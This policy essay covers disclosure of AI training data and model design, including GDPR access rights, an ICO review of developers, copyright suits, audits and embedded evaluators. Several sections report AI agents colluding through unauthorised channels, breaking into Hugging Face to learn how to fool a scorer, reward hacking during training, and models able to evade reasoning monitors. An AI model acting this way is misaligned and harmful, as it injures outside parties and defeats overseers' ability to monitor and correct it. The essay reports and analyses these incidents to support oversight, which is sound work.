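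The ruling concerns automated decisions about individuals, and the GDPR gives people rights only over information about themselves, so the ruling does not entitle the public to a chatbot's training data. A woman who wants to know whether her medical history is in a training set can rely on the GDPR's general right to learn whether a company is processing her data and to obtain a copy. The regulation's introductory text says that trade secrets may limit this right but should not lead a company to refuse all information.

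### What developers tell people about their own data

That right is of little use if the company does not know what data it holds. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published a report on the largest foundation-model developers operating there. According to National Law Review, one of its main findings was that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contained personal data. They also had trouble answering requests from individuals, because they could not easily find one person's information in a very large dataset.

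The ICO found that privacy information was often technical, and that developers scattered it across several documents. Readers often could not tell whether a notice covered users of the company's products, people whose information the company had collected elsewhere, or both. TLT adds that the ICO was concerned about developers that refused all requests of a certain kind without considering each one.

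Some of the ten developers that made or promised improvements published separate notices about model training or rewrote old ones. The programme originally covered eleven developers, but the ICO paused its work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into Grok, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026).

The ICO believes that developers cannot use technical complexity as an excuse for breaking the law, and that some models may themselves contain personal data. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* explains that whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone could use it to single out a person, link information about them or extract it. The ICO acknowledged, however, that current training methods are technically difficult to reconcile with data protection law, and said it was raising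 the matter with the government.

The changes should make it easier to find out what a company generally does and how to object, but they do not let a person check whether her data was used in training. A developer may still tell her that searching for her data is impractical, and she has no way to verify this. It is also unclear how many of the promised changes the ten companies have made. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* raises the question of what happens when a very large company ignores the law. The ICO has so far responded mainly with supervision and monitoring.

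### Late, costly and mostly sealed

People usually have to suspect that something is wrong before they can ask a court for the evidence. Anthropic downloaded most of its pirated books in 2021 and 2022. Authors sued in 2024, and some court filings stayed under seal until 21 January 2026, months after the settlement. *Kadrey* began in July 2023 and will not reach its next main hearing until 2027. CK won her first court decision in 2019 but was still trying to enforce it when the EU court ruled in 2025. By the time outsiders learn how a developer built a model, the developer may have replaced it several times.

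Most claims cost too much to bring unless people can combine them. A novelist whose book would bring her about $3,000 cannot pay lawyers and experts to search a training set. In *Bartz* the authors' lawyers agreed to seek at most 25 per cent of the fund, or up to $375 million, though the judge granted only part of their request. Running the claims process will cost about another $15 million. Such sums are possible because hundreds of thousands of copyright owners had nearly identical claims. Someone complaining about an unusual use of her medical history has no such group to join.

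A protective order also normally forbids the reviewers to use what they learn for anything except the lawsuit, so they can't warn other authors or tell a safety researcher about a fault in the data. The public sees only what reaches a judgment, a trial or an unsealed filing, and cases often settle first. Authors who sue a different developer have to negotiate again for a room, a computer and a list of datasets.

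The *Bartz* settlement needed a list of the works it covered, and authors could search this public list for their own titles. The list came closer than most disclosures by major developers to the membership check that no disclosure law yet requires. But a match shows only that Anthropic downloaded a qualifying copy of the book, not which model, if any, it trained on that copy.

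## Disclosure because of serious risk

Lawsuits usually bring out evidence years after a model's release, too late to protect anyone the model endangers in the meantime. SB 53 requires large developers to report certain safety incidents, but a developer that finds a fault in its training data before anyone is harmed may have no duty to tell the public. It then has to decide whether the danger alone justifies disclosing proprietary information.

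### Five conditions

A developer has a strong reason to disclose a secret without a legal order if:

1. the possible harm is severe
2. the secret fact bears on that harm
3. someone outside the company can act on the fact
4. telling them does not itself raise the danger
5. no less revealing statement would do

Each condition is sensible, but a developer that reads it too strictly can use it as an excuse for silence.

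Without a test of severity, any small defect could override trade secret protection. But developers often learn how severe a problem is only after something has gone wrong. The state bills that Hattingh reviewed in 2025 dealt with risks of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, they obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, limited internal data and four private code repositories. The attack killed nobody, but hardly anyone would say that OpenAI should have kept it secret. A near miss should therefore count as severe if a slightly different version could have done great harm.

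The requirement that a disclosed fact be relevant to the harm stops people from using danger as a pretext to demand everything. The width of a model's layers, for example, will seldom explain why it attacked someone. But outsiders may not know which facts matter until they have seen them, and Hattingh notes that a general description is sometimes not enough to judge a risk. The developer should at least disclose the facts that its own staff used to explain the fault.

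A warning that nobody can use does little except cause alarm, so a developer should be able to think of a plausible user before disclosing a risk. It shouldn't have to name a specific user with a plan, because developers are poor judges of who might use a warning. For example, a customer can add safeguards, another developer can search its own data for the same material, and an assessor can design a new test.

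Developers should decide whether to disclose by asking whether disclosure would prevent more harm than it adds. A requirement that it add no danger would rule out all disclosure, because even a confidential recipient can leak information. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has described its own security incidents, including the theft of a key for using public models. It classes information about architectures and training processes as highly sensitive and believes that the attackers reached none of it.

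The last condition protects trade secrets by favouring the vaguest statement that works, but a developer can publish one too vague to act on. For example, "We found and fixed a data quality issue" reveals no secrets, but it would not help a hospital decide whether to keep using the model.

Whether a developer should tell anyone depends on how severe the risk is and how relevant and useful the information is. Whom it should tell, and how much, depends mostly on how dangerous disclosure would be and how useful a vaguer statement would be.

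### Product warnings and software flaws

American product law already sets similar conditions for when sellers should warn people about a danger discovered after a sale. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of court-made rules, a seller should warn if it knows or ought to know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the cost of the warning. The "ought to know" standard is useful for AI because a developer could otherwise avoid the duty by not looking for risks.

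The law can also limit trade-secret protection for safety reasons. Hattingh notes that California denies this protection to certain health and safety data, and that federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition to challenge a company's secrecy claim.

The comparison with product warnings fails when the people at risk are not customers. A model that OpenAI had never sold to anyone put Hugging Face at risk. A warning can also be useless to the people at risk, since reading a system card does not protect anyone from an engineered disease. And unlike a warning about faulty brakes, which does not help anyone cause a crash, telling the public exactly which dangerous subject a model can answer questions about may help someone misuse it.

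Software engineers customarily use coordinated disclosure for information that helps attackers. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to write a repair, often 90 days, before publishing. OpenAI did this after its agents used a flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to gain administrator rights. It reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, later helped JFrog reproduce other flaws and check the repairs, and described the flaws publicly on 26 August.

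The custom of reporting a software flaw privately before publishing it works less well for AI models. An outside researcher who finds a software flaw can threaten to publish it if the maker does nothing, but usually only the developer knows about a fault in secret training data, and it has a strong incentive to keep the fault secret. Models are also harder to fix than software, and a fix doesn't change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

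Telling JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory also did not stop OpenAI's agents from finding others. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and the next day its agents used a different flaw to reach the internet. The people responsible for OpenAI's incident response had not yet understood this behaviour.

### Hazardous or tampered training data

Hazardous material left in a training set can meet all five conditions, particularly if it came from a source that other developers use. If a developer finds instructions for making a pathogen in a public dataset, other companies can search their own copies. Those companies, but not the public, need a way to identify the documents, such as digital fingerprints. If the material came from an archive that only one developer has licensed, other companies have nothing to search, and the useful facts are what the model learned and whether its safeguards hold.

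Filtering training data can change what a model learns, so an assessor also needs to know if a filter failed. A written description of the failure is enough, but the developer should also test the model, because a document's presence in the training data does not prove that the model can use its contents.

Telling other developers about suspected tampering gives up little secrecy, because the attacker already knows what he planted, and it may save them from training on the same text. Publishing the exact phrase that triggers a backdoor would be dangerous until the developer has removed or blocked the backdoor, because anyone could then type the phrase. Since the suspicion may be wrong, it makes sense to tell a few competent people while the evidence is weak, and to tell the public once someone has confirmed the tampering or customers need to change what they do.

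### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran the July tests to find out how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each model worked as many separate agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out long tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had taken part and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

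In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model "comparable in scale" to its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and working with other agents, among other things. The report does not include the model's parameter count, a description of its architecture or a list of datasets.

OpenAI discloses more about its reinforcement-learning tasks, which are also training data. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored and copied it, and the scoring program rewarded the result. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for this, so it gave itself control of the machine and changed the time that way. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model, and that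 serious unauthorised messages between agents rose sharply. It also found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198.

The training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, and the test then gave them obstacles they could not overcome honestly, which explains much of their behaviour. Another developer can check its own tasks for the same fault without knowing architectural details such as the number of layers in OpenAI's model.

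OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In the outside review, Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and concluded instead that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. The agents had already found out how to produce the answers. This matters for the remedy because hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive.

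Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents, along with code and real examples of their messages. Hugging Face's account of the attack included specific lines of code. Wijk and colleagues provide some of the material OpenAI left out. They quote many of the messages and explain that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another route. The exact wording might help someone repeat the experiment, but readers no longer need it to know whether OpenAI had told the agents to attack outsiders.

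OpenAI also removed details from the outside review to protect its intellectual property, including some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public one, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

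That assurance covers only the questions the reviewers were allowed to study. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the research model might have influenced OpenAI's products, for instance by generating training data for them. The reviewers could not run the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down after the attack, and they did not investigate whether it would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

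The missing training history mattered, though the missing parameter count and dataset list probably did not. OpenAI acknowledges that agents learned to use improvised channels in rare cases during the training of "some OpenAI models", but it does not name the others. It also stopped training and running models derived from the research model, without explaining what those models were for. A customer would reasonably want to know whether a model she uses learned from the same faulty tasks or from the research model's output. OpenAI could answer yes or no for each released model without publishing any of the tasks.

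### Reasoning that people cannot read

Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' motives because the models reasoned in text. OpenAI found that the agents wrote quite openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. It believes that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own tool after the event, but its assessment gives outsiders a reason to care whether a model's reasoning stays readable and truthful.

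Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes while reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the penalised words but behave as before. A design that does more of the reasoning in internal numbers, before any text appears, can also leave less for people to read.

Both concerns came up when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reported that part of the model used "recurrent depth", which passes the network's internal results through the same layers repeatedly. According to Tech Brew, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the method.

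Raschka doubts that reusing layers deserves so much attention. It adds calculation before each word appears, but so does adding ordinary layers, and a larger conventional model may also need to write down fewer steps. On this view, whether a model uses the technique is a poor measure of how much reasoning it can hide. Raschka is probably right, which weakens the case for publishing the whole architecture but strengthens the case for publishing a measurement, such as the hardest task the model can complete without writing down its steps, because the same test works for any design.

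OpenAI did publish some evidence of this kind. Its system card for Astra states that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where the model was told to try. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A few days after the release, Pachocki went further, writing that monitoring written reasoning was becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026).

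*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Pachocki and several colleagues helped write, had already asked for such disclosures. It called readable reasoning a valuable but fragile safeguard and recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and publish the results in system cards. The Astra card partly follows this recommendation.

These facts meet the conditions for disclosure fairly well. A company that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct can start checking its actions more closely once it knows the reasoning is unreliable. The company needs the test results and short answers to two questions: whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the written reasoning, and whether the design makes the model carry out, in a form people cannot read, steps that earlier models wrote down. Neither answer would let a rival build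 the model. Rivals would learn something useful from a "yes" to the design question, namely that the technique works in a leading model. But once the press has reported the technique, refusing to answer mainly leaves customers and researchers to argue over rumours.

### What developers have promised

Developers' general promises do not cover most of these facts. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that the largest developers publish a safety framework and a system card. Developers could redact parts of both and would not have to describe their training data or architecture in either. Anthropic acknowledges that developers publish such documents voluntarily and could stop, which is one reason it wants a law. The proposal would also make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework.

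Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company would aim to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The information might include relevant characteristics of the model, which could cover facts about its data or design. But this is only an aim, and the company decides when the risk is serious enough.

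Developers have sometimes disclosed more in private than they promise in public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Companies also reported incidents to METR privately, and METR considered what behaviour their training processes encouraged. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task.

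METR published that finding before the July attack, in which agents with impossible tasks behaved in much the same way. The confidential access had produced a relevant warning, but the warning did not prevent the attack. Disclosure helps only if someone with the power to stop a test acts on it. OpenAI also had its own warnings. One of its teams noticed the message board in May, and in late June its staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but decided they did not need to stop them.

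Hattingh would make part of this compulsory. He proposes that a developer should not be able to redact a trade secret from its safety framework if the public needs that information in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold it on other grounds, such as public safety, and the state could challenge the redaction. This is a good rule for documents that a developer is already publishing, but it does less to ensure that a developer discloses a fault it discovers later. Anthropic's proposal has the same weakness, because it calls for a new system card when a developer substantially revises a model, and discovering an old mistake would not by itself require one.

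### A filter that missed 0.3 per cent

Suppose a developer has released a model that customers can use only through the developer's service. According to the system card, a filter removed more than 99.9 per cent of hazardous biology documents from the training data. All figures in this example are invented.

After the release, staff run the filter on 10,000 documents that specialists have labelled as hazardous. It misses 30 of them, or 0.3 per cent. If the developer originally collected 2 million such documents, about 6,000 got through. With only 30 misses in the sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.20 and 0.43 per cent, or 4,000 to 8,600 documents. The estimate also leaves out hazardous material of any kind that the specialists did not think to label.

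The percentage does not show how dangerous the mistake is. Six thousand copies of a school textbook would matter less than ten detailed laboratory procedures. The developer therefore tests the model. If it performs no better than a properly filtered model, the developer can simply correct the system card. Suppose instead specialists find that the model could save a skilled person some work on a dangerous project.

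The developer estimates a 0.10 per cent chance that someone will misuse this knowledge within a year if it stays silent. Outside specialists who see the missed documents and the test results could help it block the dangerous answers, which would halve the chance to 0.05 per cent. They might also leak the material, which would raise the chance to 0.50 per cent. If the probability of a leak is 2 per cent, the chance of misuse after a confidential report is

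0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.059 per cent.

The confidential report is safer than silence unless the probability of a leak exceeds about 11 per cent. Publishing the documents and test results immediately would have the same effect as a guaranteed leak.

| Choice | What outsiders receive | Chance of misuse within a year (invented) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | 0.10% | The system card stays wrong and no outsider checks the repair |
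| Confidential report | Specialists receive the missed documents and test results | 0.059% | Customers still rely on the wrong figure |
| Immediate publication in full | Everyone receives the same material | 0.50% | Attackers can use it before the developer blocks the answers |
| Confidential report, then a short public correction | Specialists receive the detail; everyone later learns the true rate and the general test result | About 0.059% | Customers have to wait for the correction |

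The best choice here is a confidential report followed by a public correction. The correction can state that the filter removed about 99.7 per cent of the hazardous documents, not 99.9, and that the developer has tested the model and added safeguards. An attacker learns very little from this, but customers learn that they relied on a false figure and other developers learn that they should check their own filters.

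The result depends on the developer being able to repair its service. If it had released the weights, it could not add safeguards to copies already downloaded. Suppose outside help would then lower the chance of misuse from 0.10 to only 0.09 per cent. With the same 2 per cent probability of a leak, a confidential report would bring the chance to 0.098 per cent, hardly better than saying nothing. The developer would still owe the public a correction, but it should have had the filter checked before releasing the weights.

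## Choosing who sees the information and under what safeguards

In the faulty filter example, a confidential report was safer than silence as long as the probability of a leak stayed below about 11 per cent. That probability depends on how many people see the material and what they can take away. Suppose each specialist has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it. With four specialists, the chance of at least one leak is 2 per cent. With 23 it is 10.9 per cent, and a 24th would make silence safer. A developer with good reasons not to publish something can therefore still show it to a few people, and has to decide which people and on what terms.

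### What each recipient can do

When information is published, somebody may notice a problem that nobody was looking for, as the researcher who browsed LAION's keywords did. Confidential arrangements rarely offer this advantage. But publication also gives the information to every competitor and attacker, and the developer can't withdraw it.

A regulator can fine a developer or restrict its model, but information the regulator holds can get out through an official, a break-in, or a case against another company, if that company's lawyers ask to see the file. Regulators work for the public, though their governments may also want domestic AI companies to succeed. A government testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, has more technical staff and may be able to draw on classified knowledge of weapons, but it normally can't punish anyone. The government that funds it may want to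 use a model's hacking capabilities as well as guard against them.

Independent auditors can spend months inside a company and publish conclusions that outsiders can use without seeing the evidence. But they often work with several developers, so they can carry secrets from one to another, even unintentionally. They also want the company to invite them back. Academic researchers are more likely to ask a question that neither the company nor a regulator has thought of, but they want to publish, and some will later take jobs at a rival. A business customer can add safeguards or stop using a model, but it serves its own shareholders and may be building a competing model.

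The developer should choose a recipient for each item separately.

| Item | Suitable recipient | Form and safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds and main sources of data | Public | Published summary |
| Whether the data include one person's book or medical history | That person | Answer after proof of ownership or identity |
| Random sample of documents | Auditor or vetted researchers | Read in a secure room, with no copies |
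| Full dataset | Auditor or testing institute | Searches on the developer's machines; nobody receives a copy |
| Exact filter rules | Auditor or testing institute | Confidential; the public learns the subjects and the amount removed |
| Parameter count | Regulator; business customers | Exact or rounded figure for the regulator, a range for customers |
| Whether the model reasons in readable text | Public | Short answer, with test results |
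| Training tasks that contributed to an incident | Auditor; other developers | Full tasks for the auditor, a description for the others |
| Full architecture specification | Regulator or testing institute | Read on site, for a particular investigation |

### Protecting what the recipient sees

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer's training data contain instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The developer can start by limiting who takes part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a "clean team" studies the other firm's secrets but stays out of decisions in which it could exploit them. Each member signs a non-disclosure agreement and is liable for any breach. The agreement should also say what the auditor may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes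 a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. A company could use such a clause to suppress findings as well as to protect secrets.

Developers also worry about where evaluators will work next. According to Reuters, they have discussed banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and having their own staff watch evaluators at work. The ban is reasonable, but it would reduce the number of available evaluators when few people have the necessary skills. Constant observation is harder to defend because employees will speak less freely to evaluators in front of a minder.

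The developer can then control where the auditor works, either in its own offices or on computers that it supplies and monitors. Anthropic set up an inspection room of this kind for the authors' experts. Such a room stops reviewers from taking files away, but they can still remember what they read. It therefore protects a dataset much better than an architecture, because a reviewer can memorise the number of layers in a model but not a million documents.

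The auditor may not need to see the documents at all. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, demonstrated a way to search a private training dataset from outside. EleutherAI hosted the data and played the part of the developer. The procedure had five steps:

1. The evaluator receives mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its content.
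2. The evaluator writes a search program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The developer reads the program and approves it or asks for changes.
4. The program runs on the real data, which stay on the developer's machines.
5. The developer inspects the results and releases a summary.

The dataset held more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, with some added material on three fairly harmless biological agents. A search for "subtilis", the name of a soil bacterium, found 79 per cent of the relevant documents, and 79 per cent of what it flagged was relevant. A search for "influenza" found only 57 per cent of the relevant documents, and only 21 per cent of what it flagged was relevant. These searches could establish that the data contained some material on a subject, but not how much. The developer also keeps a good deal of control, since it sees what the evaluator is looking for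 and can hold back an awkward result. The evaluator can't be sure that the program ran on the complete dataset, a problem EleutherAI lists as future work.

Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and that signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Two parties can check that statement before each puts a secret into the enclave. In August 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside bodies use this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, including the old GPT-2 model,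 according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Hiding the questions matters because a developer that knows them can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had argued that existing methods protected evaluators' secrets particularly badly. But the Google pilot was a black-box test, so the evaluators learned nothing directly about the training data or architecture. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud service, so a sceptic has to trust that the technology keeps Google out.

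Developers might one day use cryptographic records made during training to prove which data and computing power went into a model. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that audits using such proofs might become possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily and soon. For now, auditors checking what is in a dataset have to rely mostly on locked rooms, contracts and supervised searches.

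### Redactions that somebody checks

A developer that redacts a document should give its reasons and keep the full text for inspection, as California's SB 53 broadly requires. This safeguard works only if someone compares the two versions. Hattingh found that the state bills he reviewed in 2025 mostly allowed officials to request the full text but did not require them to. Some bills also called for private auditors, but he doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge a disputed trade secret.

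Under one proposal, the developer would send its redactions and the reasons for them to the state's attorney general, who would assess them against the legal standard. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend the redaction or offer another way to convey the information, and would then publish the revised document. Checking every line of every report would take a lot of staff, but fully checking a few reports chosen at random would take fewer and still make exaggerated claims risky.

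Some outside reviewers already see confidential information by agreement with the developer. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and the published review covers both the redactions and the argument. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

A review of redactions can miss information that the developer never put in the document. Another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which it only summarized. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Reviewers should therefore ask for a list of the evidence behind each conclusion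 as well as the redacted passages.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a redaction can go too far. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review part of the report and published the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in the review, Claude criticized Anthropic for removing all mention of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an account without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Claude is hardly an independent judge of its maker, but its criticism went against Anthropic's interest, and without it, readers would not have known how much the missing passage mattered.

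### What an audit would include

Miles Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They propose four levels of assurance, each of which includes the access given at the levels below it. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

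| Level | Duration | Access to training and design information | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Company statements about training; queries to several versions of the model | $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Subsets of the training data; samples of training logs; computing records | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
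| 3, high | Years | Training data; white-box access to all models | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of data, weights and hardware, with tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor at the first level must rely on the company's account of how it trained the model, so a customer who wants a statement about training data verified needs at least a second-level audit. Even then, the company could try to steer the auditor towards the cleanest part of the data, so the auditor should choose the sample.

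Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, not just its best-known product. The attack on Hugging Face supports this approach, since OpenAI attributed most of it to an internal research model that an audit of released products would have missed. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would give auditors some leverage even without the power to compel disclosure.

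In most places, developers can choose whether to be audited. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest developers to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### What reviewers have seen so far

In 2025, outside reviewers mostly tested models. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates. It also said it had worked with the British and American government institutes and with private groups including METR and Apollo Research. Several versions are more useful than one because testers can compare them to see whether a dangerous ability or a safeguard appeared late in training.

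Outside reviewers then gained access to companies' internal evidence as well as their models. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies. Publishing the monitoring systems would have helped attackers, and these reviews did not require it.

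The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was less orderly. Reuters reports that the reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records and didn't receive a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit, though they praised the access they eventually got. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had to base their conclusions on incomplete records.

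### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The White House accord of 29 September encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is one page long and, according to Reuters, does not specify how to conduct these reviews. A developer could hire an evaluator of its choice, show it very little and still claim to have complied.

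The details were left to private negotiation. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control". Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter from evaluators calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

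Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

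Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture even from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears details of its architecture could leak through evaluators who also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR has also separated the team from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

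Withholding architecture matters to a safety assessor mainly if "architecture" covers questions such as whether the model reasons in a form that people can't read. Anthropic could solve this by routinely answering a short list of such questions and withholding only the specification. A risk assessor should not have to persuade the company that a fact is important before learning it.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, these groups can see training data, source code and unreleased models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying among other things whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes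 it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's first project covers a single large reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce may not publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

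The criticism is fair, but OpenAI's terms are better in one respect, because they allow access to source code and training data where an assessment needs them, while Anthropic's general terms exclude architecture. METR can investigate more widely at Anthropic, so it is more likely to find a problem that nobody named in the contract. It is too early to compare the findings from the two arrangements.

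### Trusting a closed circle

People outside these companies may reasonably ask why they should trust a few dozen insiders who all know one another. Confidential disclosure can also give a company an excuse to publish less, because the company can say that experts have already looked at the information. Brundage and colleagues reply that publication alone wouldn't produce justified trust either, since many details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

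A confidential audit should supplement whatever the developer can safely publish. The auditor should publish its terms of access, what it asked for and did not get, and which conclusions depend on secret evidence. Readers can then at least tell whether the auditor found no problem or was unable to look for one.

Payment creates a different conflict. Anthropic will pay Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, to serve as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The evaluators' open letter said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A favourable report from Faculty will persuade few sceptics, even if its work is excellent.

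Outside funding makes an evaluator only partly independent of developers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has other sources of money, but it still needs companies to let it in. METR and Redwood acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings, and their candour is a good reason to believe them. Their admission also shows that a developer can influence a report without paying for it or asking for changes.

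Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, disclosure of financial ties, and a body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. At their third level, someone other than the company must pay for the audit. A legal right of access would do more than any of these to protect auditors who criticize a developer, because the developer couldn't shut them out.

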